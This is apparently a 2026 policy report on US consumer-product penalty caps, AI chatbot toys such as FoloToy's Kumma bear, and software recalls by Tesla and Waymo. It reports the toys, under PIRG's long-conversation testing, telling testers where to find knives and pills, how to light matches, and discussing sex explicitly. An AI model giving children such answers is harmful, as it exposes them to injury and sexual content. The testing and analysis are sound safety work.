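The Commission adjusts the caps for inflation every five years and by statute must publish the next adjustment by 1 December 2026. Consumer prices rose by about 19 per cent between June 2021 and June 2025, so the statutory formula should give a series cap of roughly $20 million. The new caps will apply only to violations after 1 January 2027.

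Recent fines have come close to the maximum. Mondaq's *CPSC Compliance Five Tips for Product Manufacturers, Distributors and Retailers* counts at least five fines above $15 million for late reporting since 2023. They include fines against HSN, a shopping channel whose clothes steamers could spray hot water, and Generac, which makes generators. *Strong Enforcement Tools Are Needed to Protect Americans from Unsafe Products* (Griffin, 2026) describes both cases, and *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman on the Civil Penalty Settlement Agreement* (Feldman, 2023) gives a later count of injuries from HSN's steamers.

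| Company | Year of settlement | Fine | Known injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clorox | 2026 | $14.15 million | None reported |
| Generac | 2023 | $15.8 million | Five people lost parts of fingers |
| HSN | 2023 | $16 million | At least 178 |
| Johnson Health Tech | 2026 | $16.875 million | At least 71 |

Johnson paid only 19 per cent more than Clorox, even though it had at least 71 injured customers and two earlier fines for late reporting. The cap is part of the reason, since even the maximum would have cost Johnson just $275,000 more.

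### What the cap is worth

Clorox's fine comes to 38 cents for each of the 37 million bottles, which sold for $2.50 to $12.50. If a death is valued at $13 million, as in the dosage example, the fine equals the expected harm of a hazard likely to kill about one person, and the cap equals the value of 1.3 deaths. A hazard likely to kill ten people carries $130 million of expected harm, but a company that conceals it can be fined at most about an eighth of that. Lawsuits may make up some of the difference.

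The $17.15 million cap is tiny compared with the revenue of a large technology company. Amazon, which makes Alexa, had sales of about $638 billion in 2024, so it takes in that amount roughly every 14 minutes. A specialist AI developer with $50 billion of annual revenue would take in the same amount in about three hours.

Revenue is not the best measure of deterrence, however. A company deciding whether to report compares the fine with what the report would cost it. Suppose reporting leads to a recall or repair that costs R. If the company stays silent and the Commission finds out, it pays R plus a fine, F. If the chance of discovery is p, silence costs p(R + F) on average, so it is cheaper than reporting whenever

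p < R ÷ (R + F).

With F at the full $17.15 million, a developer that could stop its chatbot's lethal answers with a $300,000 filter would gain from silence only if the chance of discovery were below 1.7 per cent. If it instead had to withdraw a model and lose $1 billion in sales, silence would be cheaper unless the chance of discovery were above 98 per cent. The present cap may therefore be high enough to deter even a very rich company from hiding faults that are cheap to fix, but it is far too low when the only safe response is to stop selling the product.

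This calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and criminal penalties, which include up to five years in prison for a knowing and wilful violation. These all make it riskier not to report. But a company that delays a recall keeps the revenue it earns in the meantime.

### The argument over raising it

In 2008, Congress raised the caps on these fines from $5,000 per violation and $1.25 million per series of violations to $100,000 and $15 million. *Joint Statement of Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* quotes a Senate document that described the earlier penalties as "insufficient to motivate compliance". Kaye, a former chairman of the Commission, argued that the same conduct should now draw a substantially higher fine.

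When the Commission last adjusted the limits on fines, Peter Feldman, now its acting chairman, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman* (2021) that the new limits "may leave CPSC with insufficient tools to enforce against large ecommerce platforms", some with annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Retail Consumer Products Law's *CPSC Insights November 2021* (2021), the federal regulator of vehicle safety could then seek nearly $114 million for some series of violations.

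Five Democratic senators introduced the *Consumer Advocacy and Protection Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in August 2026. The bill would remove the limit on fines for a series of violations, raise the maximum for each violation to $250,000, and adjust that maximum for inflation every year. Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Kevin Mullin introduced a companion bill in the House on 20 November. Schakowsky argues in *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection, Hold Mega-Corporations Accountable* (2026) that the current limits let big corporations "skirt real accountability". Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

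Without the series cap, the maximum fine for Clorox would have been $9.25 trillion, at $250,000 for each of 37 million bottles. The Commission would never seek that much, and a court might well strike down such a fine as unconstitutional, but companies could no longer use the statute to estimate what they might owe. The amount would depend almost entirely on how the Commission applied the listed factors.

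The Commission has not applied them consistently, according to its acting chairman, Peter Feldman. Mondaq's *The CPSC Promises Higher Civil Penalties and More Aggressive Enforcement* reports that Feldman thought an earlier settlement with Segway, the scooter maker, was too lenient. In August 2026 he wrote that the Commission was returning to a "coherent civil penalty regime" after "years of inconsistency". Feldman (2026), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, writes that a fine should depend on the gravity of the violation, the risk to consumers, and the company's size, sophistication and compliance history. These factors are sensible, but they still don't set a dollar amount for a given risk.

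The fixed cap keeps fines too low for the worst hazards, however good the method for setting them. Raising the cap without a better method could make fines larger but no more closely related to the danger. A legislature could address both problems by replacing the fixed cap with a multiple of the expected harm, but the Commission would then have to estimate the probability of injury, which is hard even for a household cleaner.

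It is also unclear how much fines speed up reporting. Senator Peter Welch's bill summary, *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026), states that harsher penalties lead companies to invest in safety, and Griffin calls the present fines "the cost of doing business". Neither cites a study comparing how quickly companies report before and after a fine or a rise in the cap.

Two earlier fines did not stop Johnson from reporting late. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Co. and Horizon Fitness Inc. to Pay $500,000 Penalty* describes the first, also over treadmills. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Agrees to Pay $3 Million Civil Penalty* (2015) describes the second, for late reports about other exercise machines. Complaints about the T101-05 began less than three years after the second fine, and the company again failed to report them in time. But Johnson's record is weak evidence about whether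 fines deter other companies, because a company that reports promptly for fear of a fine never appears in a settlement.

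## The Kumma teddy bear and the limits of product safety law

A company can be fined for reporting a danger late only if the Consumer Product Safety Commission has authority over that danger. That authority is clear when a treadmill speeds up by itself, but much less clear when a teddy bear explains to a child how to light a match.

### What the testers found

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested toys with built-in AI chatbots. The group bought four toys, but one could not stay connected to the internet long enough to test. The other three were Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Miko 3, a small robot on wheels; and Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name.

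The testers, all adults, asked the toys about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also brought up sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour, because chatbots' safeguards tend to weaken as a conversation goes on. They set the user's age to five on Miko 3 and Grok, but Kumma had no age setting.

| Toy | Dangerous objects it helped to find | Adult topics in long conversations |
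|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Discussed sex explicitly and raised new sexual topics itself |
| Miko 3 | Matches, plastic bags | Could not hold a long conversation |
| Grok | Plastic bags | Kept to its limits |

Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model through a website. GPT-4o produced the sexual conversations. It also gave the locations, but advised the user to ask an adult for help with knives. The instructions for lighting a match came from Mistral Large, a model made by the French company Mistral. They had four steps and ended with a warning never to play with matches alone.

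The tests do not show how often the bear behaved like this. Murray and colleagues found that the toys' answers to the same question varied, and they describe their results as a sample. They also thought a child unlikely to use the word "kink", which a tester used to start one of the sexual conversations, but a small child is much more likely to ask about matches.

### A week off the market

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that it soon suspended sales of all its products. FoloToy's chief executive told CNN that the company was "conducting an internal safety audit", according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models for breaking OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid customers to endanger or sexualise anyone under 18.

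FoloToy stopped its own sales after bad publicity, and OpenAI enforced the terms under which it supplies its models. No public authority imposed either consequence.

Both suspensions were brief. Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale* quotes FoloToy's description of the break in sales as "a full week of rigorous review, testing and reinforcement". The bear still cost $99. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that it now used Coze, a chatbot platform owned by ByteDance. But Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* found GPT-4o named on FoloToy's website, and Futurism found two newer OpenAI models among the options for owners. OpenAI had therefore apparently lifted its suspension by the end of the month.

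FoloToy therefore lost about a week's sales and paid for an audit. If it normally sold 1,000 toys a week at $99, it lost at most $99,000 in revenue, and less if some customers bought later. The loss depended on how well the toys sold, and would have been the same if the bear had been ten times as likely to get a child burned.

Losing OpenAI as a supplier may not hurt a toy company much either, since other companies sell similar models. *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* (da Costa) reports a later PIRG finding that major AI companies asked toy developers for only an email address and a credit card. OpenAI also had no control over the match instructions, because a competitor's model wrote them.

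Publicity was also uneven. Miko 3 told a user whose age was set to five that matches might be "in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace". Yet FoloToy boasted that it was the only one of the three companies to suspend sales, and Engadget suspected that only FoloToy had attracted much press.

The bear seems to have improved. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, Hinduja (2026) had already cited FoloToy's response as evidence that scrutiny makes toys safer.

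Publicity did not fix another toy in the same tests. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although its maker had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first. A $120 panda from GoLabs gave testers a ten-point list of places to find knives and explained how to light a match. Publicity also does nothing about toys that nobody tests, and campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site alone. The problem does not seem confined to a few bad products. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) cites an assessment by the non-profit Common Sense Media that found more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children.

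### "Not a content regulator"

Crowell & Moring's *Playtime With AI?* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators wrote to the Commission about AI toys in January 2026. On 16 February, Feldman set out his view in a speech to the toy industry, published as *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026).

Feldman said that the Commission "is not a content regulator" and has no authority over mental, emotional or psychological harm, or over physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". But he accepted that it can act against an AI toy that presents an unreasonable risk of physical injury, which clearly covers a toy with a battery that catches fire.

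He added that the Commission had "no evidence to date" that putting AI into toys had injured children. This is weaker reassurance than it sounds because the Commission relies heavily on hospital emergency department records. A doctor treating a child's burns would record that matches caused them, but would not necessarily ask whether an AI toy had explained how to light them.

Feldman also reminded manufacturers to report under section 15(b) if they "receive reports of harm", although the duty does not depend on harm. But if the bear's answers are outside the Commission's authority, FoloToy had nothing to report and cannot be fined for reporting late.

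### Is dangerous advice a defect?

The Consumer Product Safety Act does not limit defects to a product's physical characteristics, and it defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. Feldman's position on the sexual conversations is well supported, unless a court were to read "illness" to include psychological illness. A burn, however, is clearly a personal injury.

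The harder question is whether a bear that explains how to light a match is defective. The Commission's regulation defines defects to include flaws that make a product inadequate in form or function. A defect can lie in the product's contents, warnings or instructions, and a product built exactly as designed can still be defective. Kumma is meant to talk to children, so telling them how to strike a match is a fairly clear failure of function.

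Feldman's wording leaves some room for this argument. If "physical" describes only the product's characteristics, talking is part of the bear's "operation", because that is what the bear does. If "physical" also describes the operation, the Commission can act when the bear's motor overheats but not when its advice is dangerous. The rest of Feldman's speech suggests that he meant the second, narrower reading.

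A child also has to act on the advice, but that does not usually stop a safety rule from applying. Since 1994 the Commission has required disposable lighters to be hard enough to operate that at least 85 per cent of the young children in a test cannot light them. The rule exists to prevent fires that young children start themselves. Under the regulation on defects, the Commission also considers foreseeable misuse and who is exposed to the risk. But a lighter produces the flame, whereas Kumma only tells a child how to use matches that an adult has left within reach.

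A 2010 recall comes closer. CPSC's *Home Improvement Books Recalled by Oxmoor House Due to Faulty Wiring Instructions* describes books whose errors could lead readers to wire their homes wrongly and cause a shock or fire. The publisher recalled about 951,000 copies, and CPSC listed no incidents or injuries. The risk came entirely from the instructions rather than the physical books, and harm could occur only if a reader followed them.

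That recall is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Commission does not regulate content. It is not a binding precedent, because the publisher agreed to it and no court decided whether the Commission could have required it. The two cases also differ because the wiring diagrams were wrong, while the bear's instructions for lighting a match were correct. This difference hardly helps FoloToy, because correct instructions make it easier for a small child to start a fire.

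Courts have been wary of treating information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers relied on an encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in the book, partly to protect free expression. A toy company could raise a similar objection if the Commission tried to control what its toys say. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to hold that it does.

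The match instructions could therefore be a defect under the statute, though the Commission would still have to show that the risk was substantial. Suppose there are 10,000 bears in use, that one in 1,000 explains matches to a child each year, and that one explanation in 100 leads to a fire costing $500,000. The expected harm is

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $50,000 a year,

or $5 a bear. The Commission's staff might reasonably decide that this does not justify a recall. They would have a stronger case if the bear gave the instructions to every child who asked. PIRG's tests don't provide the rates needed to choose between these possibilities, but FoloToy's logs might.

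The case for acting on the other answers is weaker, because most children old enough to ask where the plastic bags are could find them without being told.

American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024, so a judge could disagree with Feldman. But a judge is unlikely to rule on the question unless the Commission brings a case, and on Feldman's reading it would not. A later chairman could change the policy without a new law.

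### Chatbots without a body

FoloToy's bear is a physical object, which matters because the act defines a consumer product as an "article", or a component part of one, produced or distributed for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. In ordinary English, an article is a physical thing. A federal appeals court read the same word that way in a trade statute in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), holding that digital files sent over the internet were not "articles". The consumer safety statute has a different purpose, but a company that sells only an app would cite the case.

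Product safety law applies more easily to software inside a physical product. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let people silence them with a wave could switch off the alarm by accident. Nobody had reported an injury, and Nest disabled the feature with a software update. The fault was entirely in the software, but the Commission was concerned that a smoke alarm might not sound.

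The Commission has an arguable case if GPT-4o gives a child an answer through a teddy bear, but probably none if it gives the same answer through a phone app, even though the danger to the child is much the same. Far more people use chatbots on phones than in stuffed animals, so even a generous reading of the act would leave out most AI near misses.

### Standards for AI toys

Feldman wants industry to write the rules for AI toys. American toys must meet ASTM F963, a standard drafted by a committee of companies, consumer groups and technical experts. The committee's revisions normally become law 180 days after the Commission is notified, unless the Commission finds that they do not improve safety. A company that sells a toy violating the standard can face a civil penalty even if the toy has hurt nobody.

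A revision could put a price on bad answers without any argument about what counts as a defect. For example, it might require a toy to refuse 99 out of 100 scripted requests for help with matches, including some made after an hour of conversation. The rule for lighters already works similarly. However, the Commission might reject such a revision if it thinks it has no authority over content, and a manufacturer might challenge it.

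As of August 2026, federal standards covered hazards such as choking, lead and flammability but not the AI inside a toy, according to *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (2026), from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. The Toy Association's *AI in Toys* (2026) reports that the trade group is drafting its own AI guidelines. These are voluntary, so breaking them would not in itself lead to a fine.

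### Bans and bills

California has gone furthest. Its SB 867, signed on 10 September 2026, bans the manufacture and sale of toys that include a companion chatbot. The ban covers physical products for play by children under 16 and runs from the start of 2027 until 1 January 2031 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). Because it applies to safe and dangerous toys alike, it gives companies no reason to make their chatbots safer, except in the hope of selling them once the ban expires. Hinduja objects that it will also leave researchers knowing as little about AI toys in 2031 as they do now.

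The ban may not cover every talking toy. A chatbot counts as a companion chatbot only if it can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, and Miko 3 seemed to forget most of what testers told it within a few prompts.

Enforcement shares a weakness with SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, under which a plaintiff must have suffered an "injury in fact". The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the same remedies, which are civil suits for injunctions, damages and legal fees. A parent has a better argument that she was injured than the user of a free chatbot, because she paid $99 for a toy that the company had no right to sell. In *Kwikset*, the California Supreme Court accepted that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money in the sense the law required. If a court agreed with the parent, she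 could claim $1,000, about ten times the price of the bear.

Public prosecutors could probably act without finding an injured child or a disappointed parent. California's unfair competition law lets them seek a penalty of up to $2,500 for each unlawful business act, so the total for 1,000 bears sold illegally could reach $2.5 million.

Other states have considered similar measures. The Toy Association lists a New York bill that would ban chatbot toys, and Altoona Mirror's *Panel weighs 3-year pause on sales of AI-enabled toys* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania proposal to suspend sales for three years. A Maryland bill comes closer to pricing the danger. Crowell & Moring's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026) reports that the bill would require safety assessments before a toy goes on sale, restrict the toy's content, and impose penalties of up to $50,000 per violation.

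The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Children's Toy Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in April 2026, would ban chatbots in children's toys nationwide, starting 180 days after it became law. The U.S. Senate's *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that cleared committee on 5 August, would order a study of the risks, including mental and emotional injury, and give two federal agencies two years to produce a plan. The Senate bill contains no ban or penalty, and it would not settle whether the Commission can act against a toy for what it says.

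### European toy rules

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires companies to sell only safe products. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a hazard is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, which is close to expected harm. Authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous product before it has hurt anyone.

Toys are also subject to the current Toy Safety Directive, which requires that a toy not endanger health or safety when children use it as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". A regulator could more easily apply this wording than Feldman's to the match instructions, since small children foreseeably copy what a friendly voice tells them.

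The general regulation also deals with software more directly than the American act does. When authorities assess a product, they must consider its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where relevant, and the effect of separate items that change how it works. A chatbot on a remote server that supplies a bear's answers fits that description well. It is less certain that an app sold on its own is a product, because the regulation's definition covers any "item" but does not mention software.

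The regulation's recitals refer to the risks that connected products pose to children's mental health, but recitals guide interpretation and create no duties by themselves. A new Toy Safety Regulation, adopted in November 2025, goes further by including children's mental health in the safety assessment of digital toys. Most of its requirements apply only from August 2030, so until then authorities that object to a toy's sexual conversations will have to rely mainly on the general rules.

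European authorities have already acted against a children's product because of its software. In 2019 Iceland, which takes part in the EU's alert system for dangerous products, ordered a recall of the Safe-KID-One, a smartwatch sold by the German company ENOX. Strangers could exploit weaknesses in its app and server to locate or talk to the child wearing it. Iceland ordered the recall under the EU's rules on radio equipment and did not have to wait for someone to exploit the weaknesses first.

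The final text of the general regulation lets national governments set the fines, although the European Commission had proposed in 2021 that the maximum for serious breaches be at least 4 per cent of a company's turnover in the countries concerned. In a recall, the company must normally offer buyers a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund. Refunding 10,000 bears at $99 each would cost $990,000, while correcting the chatbot they all share might cost very little.

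## Recalls without injuries: Tesla's rolling stops and Waymo's school buses

Under American vehicle safety law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must recall the vehicles even if nobody has crashed, and the defect can be entirely in software. Tesla and Waymo have both recalled driving software that broke traffic laws without causing any collision they knew of.

### What counts as a defect

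The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 covers defects in a vehicle's performance as well as in its parts. It defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents". Judge Leventhal (1975) set out the main test in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, a case about broken truck wheels. General Motors blamed the failures on owners who overloaded their trucks with campers, and wanted to count only failures in trucks loaded as the owner's manual specified. The government argued that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever the cause.

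The court rejected both positions. It held that a vehicle is defective when it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Failures caused by an owner's misuse count if the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the misuse, but failures from ordinary wear do not. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read "significant" to mean merely more than a trivial number.

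The failures need not have injured many people or be likely to injure many. In a later case, General Motors predicted at most three more injuries from carburettors that could spill petrol and start a fire under the bonnet. Judge Wright (1977), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, held that the company still had to warn owners, because the Act is meant to prevent serious injuries "before they occur". He added that "good luck and swift reactions" had prevented many injuries so far, but that the luck might not last. Under tort law, by contrast, a company owes no damages for injuries that luck prevents.

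Under 49 C.F.R. Part 573, a manufacturer must report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, within five working days of determining that the defect is safety-related. Courts have held that a manufacturer cannot escape this duty by declining to decide whether a defect is safety-related. The manufacturer must also notify owners and, since Congress amended the law in 1974, provide a remedy free of charge.

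A company that breaks these duties can owe up to $27,874 for each vehicle and $139,356,994 for a related series of violations, according to the eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*. Violations involving about 5,000 vehicles reach the cap. These 2025 figures still apply because the White House budget office canceled this year's inflation adjustment in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The cap is about eight times the one for consumer products, but here too a manufacturer that promptly reports and repairs a defect owes no penalty.

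### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla added a feature called "rolling stop" to a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which drives the car under a human driver's supervision. If the driver switched the feature on, the car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car did this only if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists, visibility was good, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

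Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature. The day after the second meeting, it decided to recall 53,822 cars, and it filed its report five working days later. Tesla stated that it knew of no crashes, injuries, deaths, warranty claims or field reports related to the feature. It disabled the feature with an over-the-air software update.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). The feature worked as Tesla had designed it, so it is not obvious what counted as a "failure" under Leventhal's test. Tesla had also limited it to junctions that looked empty, which gives Musk's claim some support. But those limits protected a cyclist only if the car detected her, and a full stop would have given the car more time to do so. No court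 considered the question because Tesla agreed to the recall.

*Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign*, a repost of NHTSA's data, lists the recall as 100 per cent complete. But a year later Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same software, partly for failing to come to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023).

### Waymo's school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its driverless cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now register as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

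Waymo's monitoring detected the first such event on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of a different incident. In that incident, in Atlanta, a Waymo drove around a stopped bus and passed close to children getting off.

The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses*. School Transportation News reports that the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. A contractor screens the video for likely offences, and if the district's police agree, they mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

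By 20 November, Austin ISD had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, and listed them in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one, a Waymo drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

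Waymo had already updated its software between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether the company would stop driving at those times and whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already been repaired. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

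The five-day limit therefore gave NHTSA no early warning. Waymo's engineers had identified the fault in October, and a safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, but the company counted the five days from the board's decision almost five weeks later. A company that can repair its whole fleet remotely can fix a fault before deciding whether it is a safety defect, whereas a maker of faulty brakes has to tell owners before it can repair their cars.

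### Did the update work?

Five of the 19 Austin violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. The delay cannot explain a violation on 1 December, which the district cited as proof that the changes had not solved the problem, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

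An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. The incident happened at 7:55 a.m., during hours when the school district had asked Waymo not to operate.

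The district's count eventually reached 24. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had occurred after the update.

The update may still have reduced violations, since the period after it was much longer than the period before. Suppose the fault caused 1.5 violations a week for the eight weeks before Waymo finished the repair, and the update cut the rate to 0.5 a week for the next 36 school weeks. There would be 12 violations before the update and 18 after, even though it cut the rate by two-thirds. NHTSA could check this because it has asked Waymo how many times each car has met a stopped school bus, but the public can't because the total number of incidents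 is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

More seriously, the recall may have repaired the fault Waymo described and left others in place. The remote worker's mistake had nothing to do with cars trying to get out of a bus's way. FOX 7 Austin also reports that the district's videos date from the first week of classes in August, about a month before the first event that Waymo traces to the fault.

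### What an over-the-air recall costs

A conventional recall is expensive because mechanics have to repair each car. At $100 a car, Tesla's recall would have cost $5.4 million. Tesla instead sent a software update and mailed letters, which would have cost about $54,000 at $1 each. Waymo owned all the affected cars, so it had no customers to write to.

The only direct fines for the school bus violations were the tickets, which Bot Mutiny lists at $300 each. If Waymo was ticketed for all 24 Austin violations, it owed $7,200.

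A $300 fine may be high enough for the average violation. Surveys of bus drivers suggest that American motorists illegally pass school buses about 40 million times a year. If passing vehicles kill five pupils a year, the chance of a death is one in 8 million per violation, and at $13 million a death the expected harm is about $1.60. Injuries would add to that, but probably not enough to reach $300. But if a car that drives past while a child is still in the road has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing her, the expected harm is $13,000, and Austin's fine is the same as for the average violation.

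Unlike a ticket, NHTSA's investigation also requires the company to explain what went wrong. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to provide video of each incident, its analysis of the causes, and an account of how the software had decided to proceed. A company that fails to answer fully and on time can owe $27,874 a day, up to the same $139 million cap.

Publicity is a less certain source of pressure. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985) found that shareholders lost far more from recalls than the recalls cost. Three years later, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls, corrected errors in the data, and found little evidence of such losses. Software recalls have since become routine, and each is likely to get less attention as they become more frequent. Waymo filed one in May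 2026 because its cars might not stop for flooded lanes, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In June it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after at least 13 drove into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones* (2026).

A recall also leaves a record that later plaintiffs can use. Tesla had to state in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety exists". Judges sometimes exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident, so the letter might not help someone hurt before the recall. It would be more useful to someone hurt by the same fault afterwards, because it shows that Tesla knew of the danger, which could support a claim for punitive damages.

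The strongest pressure comes from whoever can take the cars off the road. Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to do so, because Texas bars local governments from regulating driverless cars. A 2025 state law lets the motor vehicle department suspend an operator whose cars endanger the public. For a company with 3,000 robotaxis that each earn, say, $200 a day, a week's suspension would cost $4.2 million in revenue, nearly 600 times as much as the tickets.

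### Crashes must be reported, near misses need not be

Since 2021, a standing NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. When a Waymo drove past a school bus in Austin without touching anyone, the order required no report. NHTSA's information request to Waymo therefore has a separate category for incidents that were "not reportable".

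NHTSA therefore learned of the school bus problem from a news story in one city and from the school district's bus cameras in Austin. It would probably have learned much less without those cameras. Medical device makers, by contrast, must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody.

Companies that violate the standing order can face penalties, but these also depend on a crash. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

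That penalty was for an incomplete report about a serious injury, so it puts no price on a near miss. If the car had stopped an inch short of her, Cruise would have had no crash to report. The settlement also required Cruise to report its cars' traffic violations and how it had dealt with them, which gave NHTSA some of the information it lacks about other companies. The fine was a small part of Cruise's losses. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

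California has since created a way to record traffic violations that don't cause a crash. In 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours.

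The notice carries no fine, but it is useful because it reaches the department that can restrict or suspend the company's permit. A Texas ticket costs $300 but does not automatically reach anyone with that power. The California system still depends on a police officer seeing the violation, and the cars record far more than any officer sees. If companies had to report every school bus violation that their own monitoring finds, NHTSA would have learned about the first Waymo event in September.

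### Do recalls reduce accidents?

The best-known study is *Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?* (2011), by the economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva. They compared each car model's accident numbers over time with the share of its cars that the manufacturer had recalled. A 10 per cent increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.78 to 1.6 per cent. Models whose owners were more likely to get the repair done also had fewer accidents in the following years.

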